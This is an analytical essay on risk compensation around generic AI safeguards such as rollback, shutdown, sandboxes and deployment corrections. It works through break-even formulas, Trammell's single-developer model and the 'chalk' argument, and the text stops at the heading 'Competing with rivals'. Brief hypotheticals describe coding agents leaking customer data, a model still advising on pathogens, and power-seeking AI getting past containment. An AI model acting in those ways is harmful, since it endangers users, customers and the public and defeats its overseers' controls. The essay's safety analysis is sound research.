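# Risk compensation and generic AI safeguards

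## Risk compensation and the AI safeguards it concerns

Risk compensation is riskier behaviour that people adopt because a safeguard has made a given action safer. For example, developers use coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf. A developer who can't easily undo an agent's edits might ask it to fix one function, then read every line it changed. If a button can restore the whole project in a second, the same developer may ask the agent to rewrite a large part of the program and only glance at the result. Each edit is now less dangerous, but the agent makes many more edits and the developer reads fewer of them. Whether the project is safer than before depends on how much damage the button can reverse and how much extra damage the larger task causes.

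A company might likewise release a model to millions of people because it trusts its ability to withdraw the model later. Or neither the developer nor the company might change its behavior. The developer could keep setting small tasks and retain all of the extra safety.

### Safeguards that need no list of failures

A generic safeguard is a protection that does not depend on knowing the particular failure in advance. The undo button is one example, and most others are forms of shutdown, rollback or access control.

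Shutdown stops a system that is already running. An operator ends the process, revokes the passwords and keys the system was using, or takes the model out of service. This limits how long harm can continue if somebody notices it in time, but it doesn't undo harm the system has already done.

With rollback, the operator keeps copies of the files, the database or the previous version of the model, and restores them if the new state turns out badly. This works only for things the operator has copied, so it can recover a deleted file but can't unsend an email that the agent sent to a customer.

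Access controls determine in advance what a system can reach. Permission limits may let an agent read a database but not write to it. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, may cut the agent off from the internet and from every machine but one. The great advantage of such limits over shutdown is that they work even if nobody notices a failure. But they also restrict how much work the agent can do, so its users always have a reason to loosen them.

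AI companies have their own version of these tools. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that developers preserve the ability to make "deployment corrections", meaning changes to how or whether a model is used after its release. A developer can make these corrections if it offers the model through an API, which lets customers use the model while it stays on the developer's computers.

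Generic safeguards appeal to people because nobody can list every way a general-purpose model may fail. Users give such a model tasks that its makers never tried. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with more ordinary machinery, designers can easily assume fewer behaviours than the real system can reach. A filter against a known type of bad output does nothing about a type nobody listed. An undo button, however, works the same way whether the agent wrecked the files through a bug, a misread instruction or an attacker's trick.

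But a safeguard that works against some unforeseen failures may not work against others. A hazard, meaning a way of causing harm, is covered if the safeguard would stop or reverse the harm, whether or not anyone foresaw it, and uncovered otherwise. The undo button covers a corrupted source file but not a customer list that the agent has posted on a public website, and many unforeseen hazards may be uncovered in the same way. Guest and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a developer trains a language model to refuse advice on turning viruses into weapons, but the people who decide on its release do not realise that it still gives advice on other pathogens. The distinction matters for risk compensation because larger tasks bring more chances of every sort of failure. The developer with the undo button will see more corrupted files and more leaks, and the button will help only with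 the files.

### Risk compensation and its near relatives

The definition can be stated as a small experiment. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tests language models for human cognitive biases, describes a decision with a risky option and asks how likely the decision-maker is to take it. A second version adds that a new regulation has reduced the risk. The difference between the two answers shows whether compensation occurs and how strong it is.

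That experiment measures a change in behaviour, but not how much protection is lost as a result. The offset is the share of a safeguard's expected reduction in harm that is lost because behaviour changes. A traffic safety text from Science Serving Society illustrates an expected reduction with a redesigned guard rail that, by engineers' estimates, makes a driver 10% less likely to die on hitting it. The text notes that such estimates assume road users behave exactly as they did before. Suppose engineers expected deaths to fall by 10%, but they fell by only 6% because drivers took bends faster. The offset would be 40%. If deaths did not fall at all, it would be 100%, and if they rose, it would be above 100%, meaning the safeguard backfired.

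Risk homeostasis is a stronger claim than risk compensation, and the psychologist Gerald Wilde made it about road users. It holds that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a target level, much as a thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that a population aims at. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on health and safety at work, that level depends on what people think they gain and lose by safe and unsafe choices. If Wilde was right, a safeguard that doesn't change the target will eventually have an offset of 100%. Risk compensation can be partial, so an offset of 30% would still count as compensation even though it would refute homeostasis.

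Risk compensation often looks the same from outside as what economists call moral hazard. *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard of geoengineering?* (Tsipiras and Grant, 2022) takes its definition from economics, where moral hazard occurs when insured people expose themselves to more of a risk because they no longer bear its full consequences. Insurance doesn't make the harm less likely or smaller, but somebody else pays for it. A firm that becomes careless with its data because an insurer will cover the loss shows moral hazard, whereas a firm that becomes careless because it can restore the data is compensating. The two can occur together. The undo button protects the developer's own files, but the customers suffer if the larger task ends in a leak.

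Automation complacency is a decline in attention after automation has been reliable for a long time. For example, a developer reads an agent's first fifty commands carefully but approves the two-hundredth without looking, because nothing has gone wrong. No one has added a safeguard, and the developer may not have decided to be less careful. This makes risk compensation harder to measure, because a decline in review over time could reflect either complacency or compensation. Telling them apart requires comparing users with and without the safeguard, or the same users before and after they got it.

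Crowding out occurs when outside work replaces some of a company's own, as when a university publishes a good monitoring tool and an AI company then cancels its own monitoring project. The company may well still release the same model to the same customers. In risk compensation, the company changes what it releases, or how widely.

Risk compensation can occur even when people understand the safeguard correctly. Guest and colleagues treat a "false sense of security", in which people believe a system to be safer than it is, as a separate problem. Our developer may know exactly what the undo button can and cannot restore, and still reasonably set a larger task. Overconfidence can make matters worse, especially when people think the safeguard covers a hazard that it doesn't.

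Risk compensation occurs in some settings and not in others, according to a 2000 review by Hedlund that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* summarises. It depends on whether people can see the safety measure, perceive an effect from it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and control the situation. The developer with the undo button meets all four conditions. A chatbot user does not meet the first if the provider's filter is hidden, but the provider's managers can see the filter, and they decide how widely to offer the chatbot.

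### Wider use and greater autonomy

People can respond to an AI safeguard by using the system more or by watching it less. The first response increases exposure, which is how much people use a system, how many of them use it, on what tasks and with what access. The second increases autonomy, which is how much the system does without a person approving or watching each step. Lawyers and economists make a similar distinction when writing about accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on insurance for the most capable AI systems, separates an actor's activity level, such as how many miles they drive, from their care level, such as how cautiously they drive each mile. Wider use of an AI system resembles driving more miles, and greater autonomy resembles taking less care per mile. The comparison for autonomy is loose, because an agent that needs no watching also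 frees its user to run more agents.

Unlike wider use, greater autonomy can weaken the safeguard itself. Shutdown and rollback usually depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. A user who stops watching because there is an undo button will either miss a mistake or notice it later, when the agent has already built a day's work on it.

Safeguards may also change how bad a failure is. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) compares an AI safety measure to the chalk on a climber's hands, which lets her climb higher, where a fall is worse. The paper concludes that under its assumptions it would be better to withhold the safety measure. Those assumptions are strong, and include that the measure is certain to delay the first failure until the system is more powerful and that a failure at that point does more damage. A generic safeguard that also limits the damage, as a sandbox can,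 does not fit these assumptions well.

More use is not a failure in itself. People use AI systems because they benefit from them, and a developer who finishes a week's work in an afternoon has gained a good deal. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a related point that if nobody could build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying rather than crash constantly. Having few crashes because nobody flies would not be a success for aviation safety. Reynolds (2014), in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard*, similarly argues that technologies for cooling the planet could be a net benefit to people and the environment even if they led governments to cut emissions less. So an offset of 100% can leave everyone better off if total harm returns to its original level and the useful work has doubled. This is much less reassuring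 where the harm is irreversible or falls on people who get none of the benefit.

### What a safety case takes for granted

Risk compensation is a particular problem for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an AI agent, the argument might be that certain employees will give it certain tasks, that it will have access to certain files, that a person will approve anything irreversible, and that rollback will take care of the remaining mistakes. Such an argument is usually based on a fixed pattern of use. But rollback may lead the employees to give the agent more files and stop reading the approval requests within six months. The safety case, though accurate for the original use, would then no longer describe how the agent is used.

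Kroll and colleagues explain why evidence that a component is safe in one use may not hold in another. Engineers test a component under assumed conditions, but accidents arise from the whole system, including the people in it, and can happen even when every component works as specified. They cite Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 had already performed successfully in a military tanker. The airliner's version had key differences that pilots did not know about, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year after a series of fatal accidents. The Boeing case did not involve risk compensation, but when people do compensate for a safeguard, the safeguard itself helps create the same kind of gap between tested and real use.

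The decision to release a system has the same weakness. Carlsmith lists reasons why a company or government might deploy an AI system that will go on to seek power in unintended ways, and one is that the decision-makers expect to contain or correct the bad behaviour. Guest and colleagues recommend deployment corrections as a remedy for releases that rest on a mistaken belief in safety, and the advice seems sound for that purpose. But a company that knows it can correct a release also has less reason to hold it back.

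### From car design to AI

Risk compensation is also called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman. In 1975 Peltzman studied American rules from the 1960s that required manufacturers to fit cars with seat belts, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, among other things (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Later accounts, such as *Alignment Backfire* (2026), sometimes misdescribe these rules as laws that made people wear seat belts. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not changed the highway death rate, but this result has not held up well. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* reports that seat belts did save lives and that Peltzman accepted later criticism of the data. The idea has persisted despite this, and Wilde's theory, which followed in 1982, covered illness and death from unhealthy habits as well as road accidents.

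Writers on AI took up risk compensation about forty years later, at first through models of competition. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled rival states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. They found that when the rivals are holding back from its riskiest versions, compensation will weaken or even reverse the benefit of making those versions safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrated a related model with companies that all learn a cheap way to make AI systems safer, yet some years later are using systems as risky as ever. The group thinks that compensation usually reduces the benefit of safety technologies without eliminating it, as with bicycle helmets, but that competition makes AI different.

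Guest and colleagues gave the idea its best-known name in this field, the "dangerous valley problem". Their argument concerns alignment, meaning how far a system acts as its developer intended. If a system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer will keep it back, because the developer would lose more from a catastrophe than it would earn from the release. If the system is very well aligned, the developer releases it and society is mostly safe. In the valley between, the risk is low enough for release to benefit the developer but still too high for everyone else, who would bear much of the harm. A safety improvement that only moves a system from very badly aligned into the valley therefore makes society less safe, which the report identifies in a footnote as an example of risk compensation. The developer in the argument judges the risk more or less correctly. In 2024 the economist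 Philip Trammell used a simple model of one developer with no rivals to show that increased risk-taking can still offset 100% or more of a safety improvement's benefit.

Most of this work is about making AI systems less likely to misbehave, with little on undo buttons or sandboxes. The same reasoning applies to these safeguards, since a developer who weighs the gains of a release against its expected losses has the same incentive whether alignment or a reliable shutdown procedure has lowered the losses. However, these arguments are theoretical. They show how compensation could arise but don't establish how large it is when people get a safeguard in practice.

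## How wider use can cancel a safeguard's protection

A safeguard makes each use of an AI system less dangerous, so people can use the system more before total harm returns to its old level. How much more depends heavily on the share of the original harm that the safeguard can't prevent.

### The break-even factor

Suppose a company uses a coding agent. For every thousand tasks, let c be the expected harm from covered hazards, such as corrupted files, and u the expected harm from uncovered hazards, such as leaked customer lists. (Expected harm is the damage each possible failure would do multiplied by its probability, summed over all failures.) Without a safeguard, the total expected harm per thousand tasks is c + u.

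The company then installs a rollback tool that stops or reverses a share e of the covered harm. Covered harm falls to (1 − e)c, while uncovered harm stays at u. If the company also multiplies its use by a factor x, the total becomes:

total harm = x × [(1 − e)c + u]

The break-even factor is the value of x that brings this total back to c + u:

break-even factor = (c + u) / [(1 − e)c + u]

Suppose c is 80, u is 20 and the tool removes 90% of the covered harm. Harm per thousand tasks then falls from 100 to 8 + 20 = 28, and the break-even factor is 100/28, or about 3.6. The table shows what happens as use grows.

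| Use, as a multiple of the original | Covered harm | Uncovered harm | Total harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without the safeguard | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 28 | 0% |
| 2 | 16 | 40 | 56 | 39% |
| 3 | 24 | 60 | 84 | 78% |
| 3.6 | 29 | 71 | 100 | 100% |
| 4 | 32 | 80 | 112 | 117% |

The company expected the tool to reduce harm by 72. If the company doubles its use, harm falls by only 44, which is 28 less than expected, an offset of 39% (28/72). The offset also equals (x − 1) divided by (break-even factor − 1), where x is the factor by which use grows.

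At triple the original use, total harm is still lower than before the company had the tool, but uncovered harm has tripled from 20 to 60. This matters if different people suffer the two kinds of harm. The total doesn't show that the company's developers lose far fewer files while its customers face three times as many leaks.

Even a perfect rollback tool would not help with the leaks. With e at 100%, harm per thousand tasks is just u, so the break-even factor is 100/20 = 5, compared with 3.6 for the 90% tool. Perfecting the tool would matter more if the uncovered share were smaller. With c at 95 and u at 5, the factor is 6.9 for the 90% tool and 20 for the perfect one. If half of the original harm were uncovered, perfecting the tool would only raise the factor from 1.8 to 2.

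Road safety research has used a similar calculation. The guard rail example in the previous section comes from a book chapter, *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), which multiplies the safety improvement that engineers expect by (1 + f) to get the actual improvement. Here f is the effect of changes in users' behaviour, and the offset is −f. If f is positive, people become more careful and safety improves by more than the engineers expected. In the example above, the company would then use its agent less than before, and the offset would be negative. According to the chapter, f is extremely unlikely to be exactly zero for any measure that road users know about. This is a reason to expect some change in behaviour after a visible safeguard, though the change may be too small to matter.

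### When harm grows faster than use

The formula treats every extra thousand tasks like the first thousand. This will often be wrong, especially if the company also gives its agent more autonomy.

How much autonomy an agent has is partly a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a highly capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Suppose the company drops that requirement because rollback has made mistakes easy to undo. Harmful actions become more frequent because nobody rejects them beforehand. They may also become more severe because a mistake can continue for longer before anyone stops it.

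In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) write expected loss as the product of the probability that a system fails, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the expected severity of that harm. In their derivation, more automation raises only the probability that a failure leads to harm, and severity stays fixed. That seems too simple, because their main example suggests that severity also depends on how quickly people stop a failure. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before its operators halted the system. If the losses built up evenly, halting the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million, even with the same error.

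*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that help run computer networks, proposes a general qualitative rule that autonomy makes failures more severe. When an agent that only gives advice fails, it mostly wastes people's time or misleads them, whereas an agent that acts can make unsafe changes that operators are slow to roll back. The survey does not measure this effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the effect of autonomy also depends on what the agent can reach and how easily someone can interrupt it, so the rule will have exceptions. An agent in a tight sandbox, for example, might work unwatched all night without being able to do much damage.

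Suppose the company doubles its use and also stops watching closely. People now notice mistakes later, so rollback removes only 60% of the covered harm instead of 90%. Harm per thousand tasks is 32 + 20 = 52, and doubled use brings the total to 104. This offsets 106% of the expected protection, compared with 39% when the company doubled its use but kept up its supervision, so the safeguard has backfired slightly. If leaks also became twice as harmful because nobody cut them short, the total would be 144.

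Harm can also grow faster than use when failures spread. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, warns that local failures can cascade when many people rely on the same models and data. In an extreme case, where every agent could pass its failures to every other, total harm might grow with the square of use, and the break-even factor in the example would fall to the square root of 3.6, or about 1.9. But harm can grow more slowly than use if the extra tasks are easier than the original ones, or if one user discovers a fault that the provider then fixes for everybody. The company could then expand its use to more than 3.6 times the original level before it lost the benefit.

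### Why people misjudge uncovered harm

A company that knew c, u and e could calculate its break-even factor and keep growth in use well below it. In practice, companies will learn a lot about c and very little about u.

Suppose that the covered harm of 80 comes from 50 mistakes in every thousand tasks, each causing 1.6 units of harm, and that the uncovered harm of 20 comes from one leak in every thousand tasks. A developer who has run 200 tasks will have seen about ten mistakes and undone about nine of them, and there is an 82% chance that they have seen no leaks. This experience suggests that the tool works, yet leaks now account for 20 of the 28 units of harm that remain. Some leaks also stay hidden because nobody tells the developer that a stranger has copied the list.

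Experiments suggest that people who learn about risks in this way give too little weight to rare events. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave gambling problems to 100 students. Half of the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average. It was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds, but only 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

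The students' stopping early explains much of this. The median number of clicks was 15 per problem, and 78% of the students in the clicking group saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. People who draw small samples are more likely to see a rare event too seldom than too often. If people each draw 20 times from a source with a 10% chance of some event, they should see it twice on average, but 39% will see it once or never, compared with 32% who will see it more than twice.

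The rare events in this experiment had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%. A serious leak may be far rarer, in which case even fewer people will have experienced one. But the students learned only from their own clicks, whereas developers also hear about other people's disasters. According to Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, people who have only read about a choice are at first too sensitive to rare outcomes, and feedback then leads most of them to act as if "it won't happen to me." So a developer who has just read about a terrible leak may be too cautious for a while, then relax after some uneventful weeks.

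Misjudging u can lead the company to increase total harm while believing it has reduced it. Suppose the company puts u at 5 instead of 20 and gets everything else right. It will believe that the tool cut harm per thousand tasks from 85 to 13, and that it can expand use 6.5-fold before losing the benefit. If it expands use fivefold, it will expect total harm of 65, below the 85 it believes it started with. The true total will be 140, compared with 100 before it had the tool.

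Wei Dai's 2025 essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* applies similar reasoning to whole companies and governments. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that leaders can see and understand them, and leaders are unlikely to allow a system's release until these are solved. Other problems are too obscure to delay a release. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the rest. In the terms used here, progress on visible harm increases use while u is still large and uncounted.

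Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One doubted that leaders would wait even for problems they could see, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. If this reader is right, solving visible problems has little effect on when leaders release a system, and the offset would be small. Another distrusted arguments that oppose a clear improvement because people might respond to it badly. The essay itself also mentions a counterargument it attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve some visible problems first to learn how to solve the obscure ones. In that case, work on c would eventually reduce u as well.

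### Climbing higher before the fall

The extra harm discussed so far comes from people using a system more or watching it less. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that a safeguard may instead add harm by delaying the first failure until AI is more powerful. They compare safety measures to a climber's chalk, which can help the climber get higher before falling.

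Strictly speaking, their climber is not compensating for risk, because she would climb as far as she could with or without the chalk. The chalk only delays her fall. So the argument could hold even if nobody became less careful, as long as AI systems keep growing more powerful while the safety measure delays the first failure.

The argument has four premises:

1. We are sure that a safety failure will occur. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
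2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide the safety measure than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, we should withhold the safety measure. The argument doesn't apply to most everyday precautions. Sterilising a surgical instrument, for example, doesn't let the instrument become more dangerous over time. The argument also doesn't seem to apply to a pause in AI development. In a discussion of *AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a pause is the main measure safety advocates want, and that it would stop AI from becoming more powerful.

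Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider several replies, including the optimists' suggestion that safety may improve faster than danger grows, so that the failure never comes. They answer that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, including the physical devices that shut off the power. They add that near-perfect safety demands great precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage more or less at random. Even if safety usually stays ahead of danger, it may fall behind for a while, and the later this happens, the worse the result.

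Those who favour what the paper calls holism reply that we shouldn't focus on the first failure. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village, you should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times as deadly. The philosophers accept this example but respond that AI is less clear-cut, because the loss of the village might prompt the town to protect itself, and a good safety record might attract funding that brings the final catastrophe sooner. These points are reasonable, but they make the conclusion depend on how people react to accidents and to apparent safety, which the four premises don't settle.

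The most important reply for shutdown and rollback is mitigation, which means reducing the damage when a failure occurs, like a net under the climber. The paper says ordinary mitigation can be valuable, unless it encourages people to build more powerful systems faster. It says mitigation is unlikely to do much against an extreme catastrophe, since undoing damage is harder than causing it and nobody can bring back the dead. But it also says that climbing with good handles fixed to the rock "could be a great idea". The handles make a fall less likely, and the climber can grab them to slow herself if she does fall, so the expected injury may be smaller even though she climbs higher.

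A sandbox with a reliable shutdown procedure looks more like the handles than the chalk, so whether it is worth having also depends on a break-even point. If it reduces the expected damage of a failure from 100 to 28, it still helps unless it leads people to build systems so much more powerful that failures become more than 3.6 times as damaging.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, that failure is certain. The paper's "non-deterministic" version allows for uncertainty only about how bad a failure would be and how much the safety measure would raise the height of the fall. Suppose that failure itself is uncertain. Without the measure, AI fails early with probability q and does damage d. With the measure, it fails later with probability p and does greater damage D. The measure then raises expected damage only if p × D is greater than q × d. If early failure is certain and a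 late one would be ten times as bad, the measure is worth having as long as it brings the chance of failure below 10%. If a late failure would be only twice as bad, anything below 50% is enough. Without certain failure, then, the argument holds only for some values of these numbers, and it no longer gives a general reason to withhold safety measures.

Whether small yearly risks make failure almost certain in the long run depends on whether people keep reducing them. A constant 1% risk each year gives a 63% chance of failure within a century and near certainty within a thousand years. But if people could halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total chance of failure would stay below 2% forever.

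In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that safe AI has no stable resting point, because researchers will keep making systems more powerful as long as they remain safe. This is a prediction that developers will compensate for risk, and it needs evidence about what developers actually do. The paper's illustrative estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from 1 in 10,000 for a strong optimist to 66% for a pessimist, so it doesn't treat disaster as certain.

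The same paper describes another way that preventing an accident could do harm. In its example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, people miss the warning that might have persuaded them to stop the development of more powerful systems, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. But the paper says this doesn't justify letting any particular accident happen, because preventing one would certainly spare its victims and may barely change the chance of a ban on more powerful AI.

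## Why developers may spend added safety on riskier deployment

The break-even factor is the growth in use that would cancel a safeguard's protection. Whether a developer expands use that far depends on what it could gain and lose from a bolder release. In some economists' models of this choice, a developer that understands the risks perfectly still takes on enough extra risk to more than cancel the added safety.

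### A single developer

The simplest case has no rivals in it. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, supposes that an AI developer's system will either cause an existential catastrophe, which wipes out humanity, or turn out to be safe. People outside the company have already done an amount of safety work, S. The developer then picks C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it releases it. The probability of survival is

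P = e^(−C/S)

The probability of survival is 1 when C is 0. It falls as C rises, but more slowly when S is large. When a reader pointed out that some useful AI systems pose no threat to humanity, Trammell replied that C = 0 stands for the most capable of these.

The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k. Here k is the value of life without the risky system, compared with catastrophe. It may look odd that value rises in a straight line with C, but this is only a choice of units, because one unit of C means whatever increase in capability is worth one unit of value to the developer. The developer therefore maximises

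(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

Raising C makes survival more valuable but less likely. The derivative with respect to C is

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

which is zero when C + k = S. So the best choice is C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is smaller than k. Putting this choice back into the formula for survival gives, once S exceeds k,

P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

This probability falls as S rises. With k = 1, the probability of survival is 1 at S = 1, 0.61 at S = 2 and 0.47 at S = 4, and it approaches 0.37 as S grows without limit.

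Suppose S doubles from 2 to 4. If the developer had kept C at 1, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 39% to 22%. Instead the developer triples C to 3, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 53%. The offset is 178%.

The tripling comes from how the developer balances gains against losses. One more unit of C raises the value of survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and cuts the probability of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The developer chooses C so that these proportions are equal, so when S doubles, C + k must double too. Because k is fixed and positive here, C must more than double. If k were 0, C would grow in proportion to S, survival would stay at 0.37 and the offset would be 100%. Survival would improve only if k were negative, meaning the developer thinks life without the system is worse than catastrophe. Trammell presumes that a positive k is more typical, which seems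 right.

The same formula applies to less extreme harms, as long as the deployment has one bad outcome of fixed value. The danger per unit of C is 1/S, so a rollback tool that divides the danger of each task by 3.6, like the one in the previous section, multiplies S by 3.6. A developer with k = 0 would then expand by exactly the break-even factor. One with k = 1 that started at S = 2 would expand more than sixfold.

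### Added safety as a cut in the price of capability

Trammell compares the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. A government that wants people to eat more carrots can pay for better carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper. The shopper will probably buy more carrots, but she may buy more, fewer, or the same number of potatoes. If she finds the two much alike, she will replace some potatoes with carrots. If she likes a fixed ratio of them in her stew, she will spend some of her savings on more potatoes.

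In the comparison, carrots are capability and potatoes are the probability of survival. Doubling S lets the developer have twice as much C at the same probability of survival, which is like halving the price of carrots. When k is positive, capability can partly substitute for the probability of survival, because the developer will accept a lower chance of survival if survival is worth more. The developer adds so much capability that its probability of survival ends up lower than before.

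The developer is still better off by its own standards. With k = 1, its expected value rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.21 at S = 2 and 1.89 at S = 4. A developer can therefore take more risk in response to better safety without making a mistake.

The size of the effect depends on the formula for survival. Trammell also tries P = 1 − C²/S and finds that with k = 0, survival stays at two thirds whatever S is, so the offset is again 100%. With k = 1, more safety work lowers survival under both formulas, but much less under this one. As S rises from 1 to 5, survival falls from 0.89 to 0.80, compared with a fall from 1 to 0.45 under the exponential formula.

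### When extra capability stops paying

So far C can grow without limit. In reality, bigger systems cost more, and people want only so much from them at any given time. Trammell therefore adds a cap on C. The table uses k = 1 and a cap of 3.

| Safety work, S | C without a cap | Survival | C with a cap of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
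| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the cap, survival is U-shaped. It falls until the developer reaches the cap at S = 4, then rises because all further safety work goes into making the same system safer. S has to triple from 2 to 6 to bring survival back to 0.61. Trammell gives aviation as a likely example of a U-shape, since few people would fly in planes as dangerous as the first prototypes, and today's passengers would gain little from reckless flying.

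The sharp turn at the cap is an artefact. Trammell thinks it more plausible that compensation fades gradually, so that people would fly slightly more if planes became 1% safer, even if the planes were already very safe.

Because of the U-shape, a safeguard with large gaps can lower survival. If half of the original danger comes from uncovered hazards, even a perfect rollback tool can only double S. A developer that starts at S = 2 would then move to S = 4, which has the lowest survival in the table. If only a fifth of the danger is uncovered, a perfect tool multiplies S by five, and survival rises from 0.61 to 0.74.

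A model of ordinary business losses has a similar shape. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, studies a firm that decides how broadly to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. The damage from a breach depends partly on λ, which is low if the firm has good access controls and containment. The firm's best level of deployment, as long as λθ is above 1, is

θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

where θ is how capable the AI is and μ is how ready the firm is to use it. Better containment lowers λ and so raises deployment. Choi sees this as an advantage, since firms can then put more of AI's ability to work.

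The firm's expected breach loss is its deployment multiplied by √(λθ), and better containment can raise or lower it. Suppose, for illustration, that θ = 4 and μ = 3. At λ = 2.25, the firm deploys 2 units of AI and expects to lose 6 from breaches. If better containment cuts λ to 1, the firm deploys 4 units and expects to lose 8. Had it stayed at 2 units and only adjusted its security spending, it would have expected to lose 4, so the extra deployment offsets 200% of the reduction. The expected loss returns to 6 at λ = 0.25 and falls to about 2.6 at λ = 0.1. Moderately better containment can therefore increase a firm's expected breach losses even while its profits rise, whereas much better containment reduces those losses and raises profits.

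### Mistaken beliefs and delays

People often attribute risk compensation to users mistakenly thinking a safeguard works better than it does. In Trammell's model, mistakes can increase the offset, reduce it or leave its direction unchanged.

Suppose the developer always believes there is twice as much safety work as there really is. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is 0.37 at S = 1, 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.17 at S = 4. These figures are all much lower than those for a well-informed developer, but added safety work lowers survival in both cases.

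Misjudging what extra safety work achieves matters more. If the developer overestimates the effect by treating S as S squared, it responds to an increase in S from 2 to 4 by raising C from 3 to 15, and survival falls from 0.22 to 0.02. If it underestimates the effect by treating S as the square root of S, it responds to an increase from 4 to 16 by raising C from 1 to 3. Survival then rises from 0.78 to 0.83, with an offset of 69%. With a well-informed developer, survival would fall from 0.47 to 0.39 over the same range.

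For this reason Trammell recommends safety work that seems less effective than it is. But users seldom see the gaps in rollback, so it may well seem more effective than it is.

Another reader doubted that developers and safety researchers want very different things, and thought they mainly disagree about how large the risks are. Trammell agreed that this could be the bigger difference, but said it changes little in the model unless the two groups also disagree about how much additional safety work reduces the danger.

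Added safety reduces risk until the developer deploys a more capable system. If S doubles from 2 to 4 and the developer needs two years to build that system, it will run the old one with better protection for those two years, with C still at 1. Survival with the old system is 0.78. Trammell thinks this delay is one reason studies usually find that safety measures do some good. The delay also makes the long-run effect hard to measure, because a researcher who sees no change a month after publishing a safety technique may have looked too early.

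The delay probably varies widely between safeguards. A company may need many months to train a larger model, but a programmer can give an agent more permissions within a minute of installing a sandbox.

### Developers that are not holding back

The main objection in the post's comments is that compensation requires "meaningful restraint". Developers can only respond to better safety by taking more risk if fear of an accident was limiting them before. One reader thought this fear was not limiting AI developers and might never do so. If they are already building and releasing systems as fast as they can, they can't offset safety work by speeding up, so the work is simply good. In the table, such a developer has already reached the cap.

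Trammell largely agreed about the present. In 2024 AI systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns weren't restraining developers much. But this could change if developers become able to build systems that promise enormous benefits and also pose large risks. They would then have good reason to hold back, and each improvement in safety would tempt them to go further. A later section examines developers' actual decisions to see whether they hold back now.

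The same reader also replied that, in a future where everybody is cautious, the greatest danger might come from whichever developer most underestimates the risk and goes ahead alone. Much safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are, so it could reduce this danger even if compensation is strong. This is a good defence of research that measures risk, but a weaker one of an undo button, which makes failures less damaging without necessarily teaching anyone why they happen.

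Trammell concludes that an offset above 100% is likely if people prefer life without the system to catastrophe and are also holding back a lot. In most fields, the offset is probably smaller because at least one of these conditions fails. Trammell doesn't claim to know whether compensation is large for AI.

### Competing with rivals

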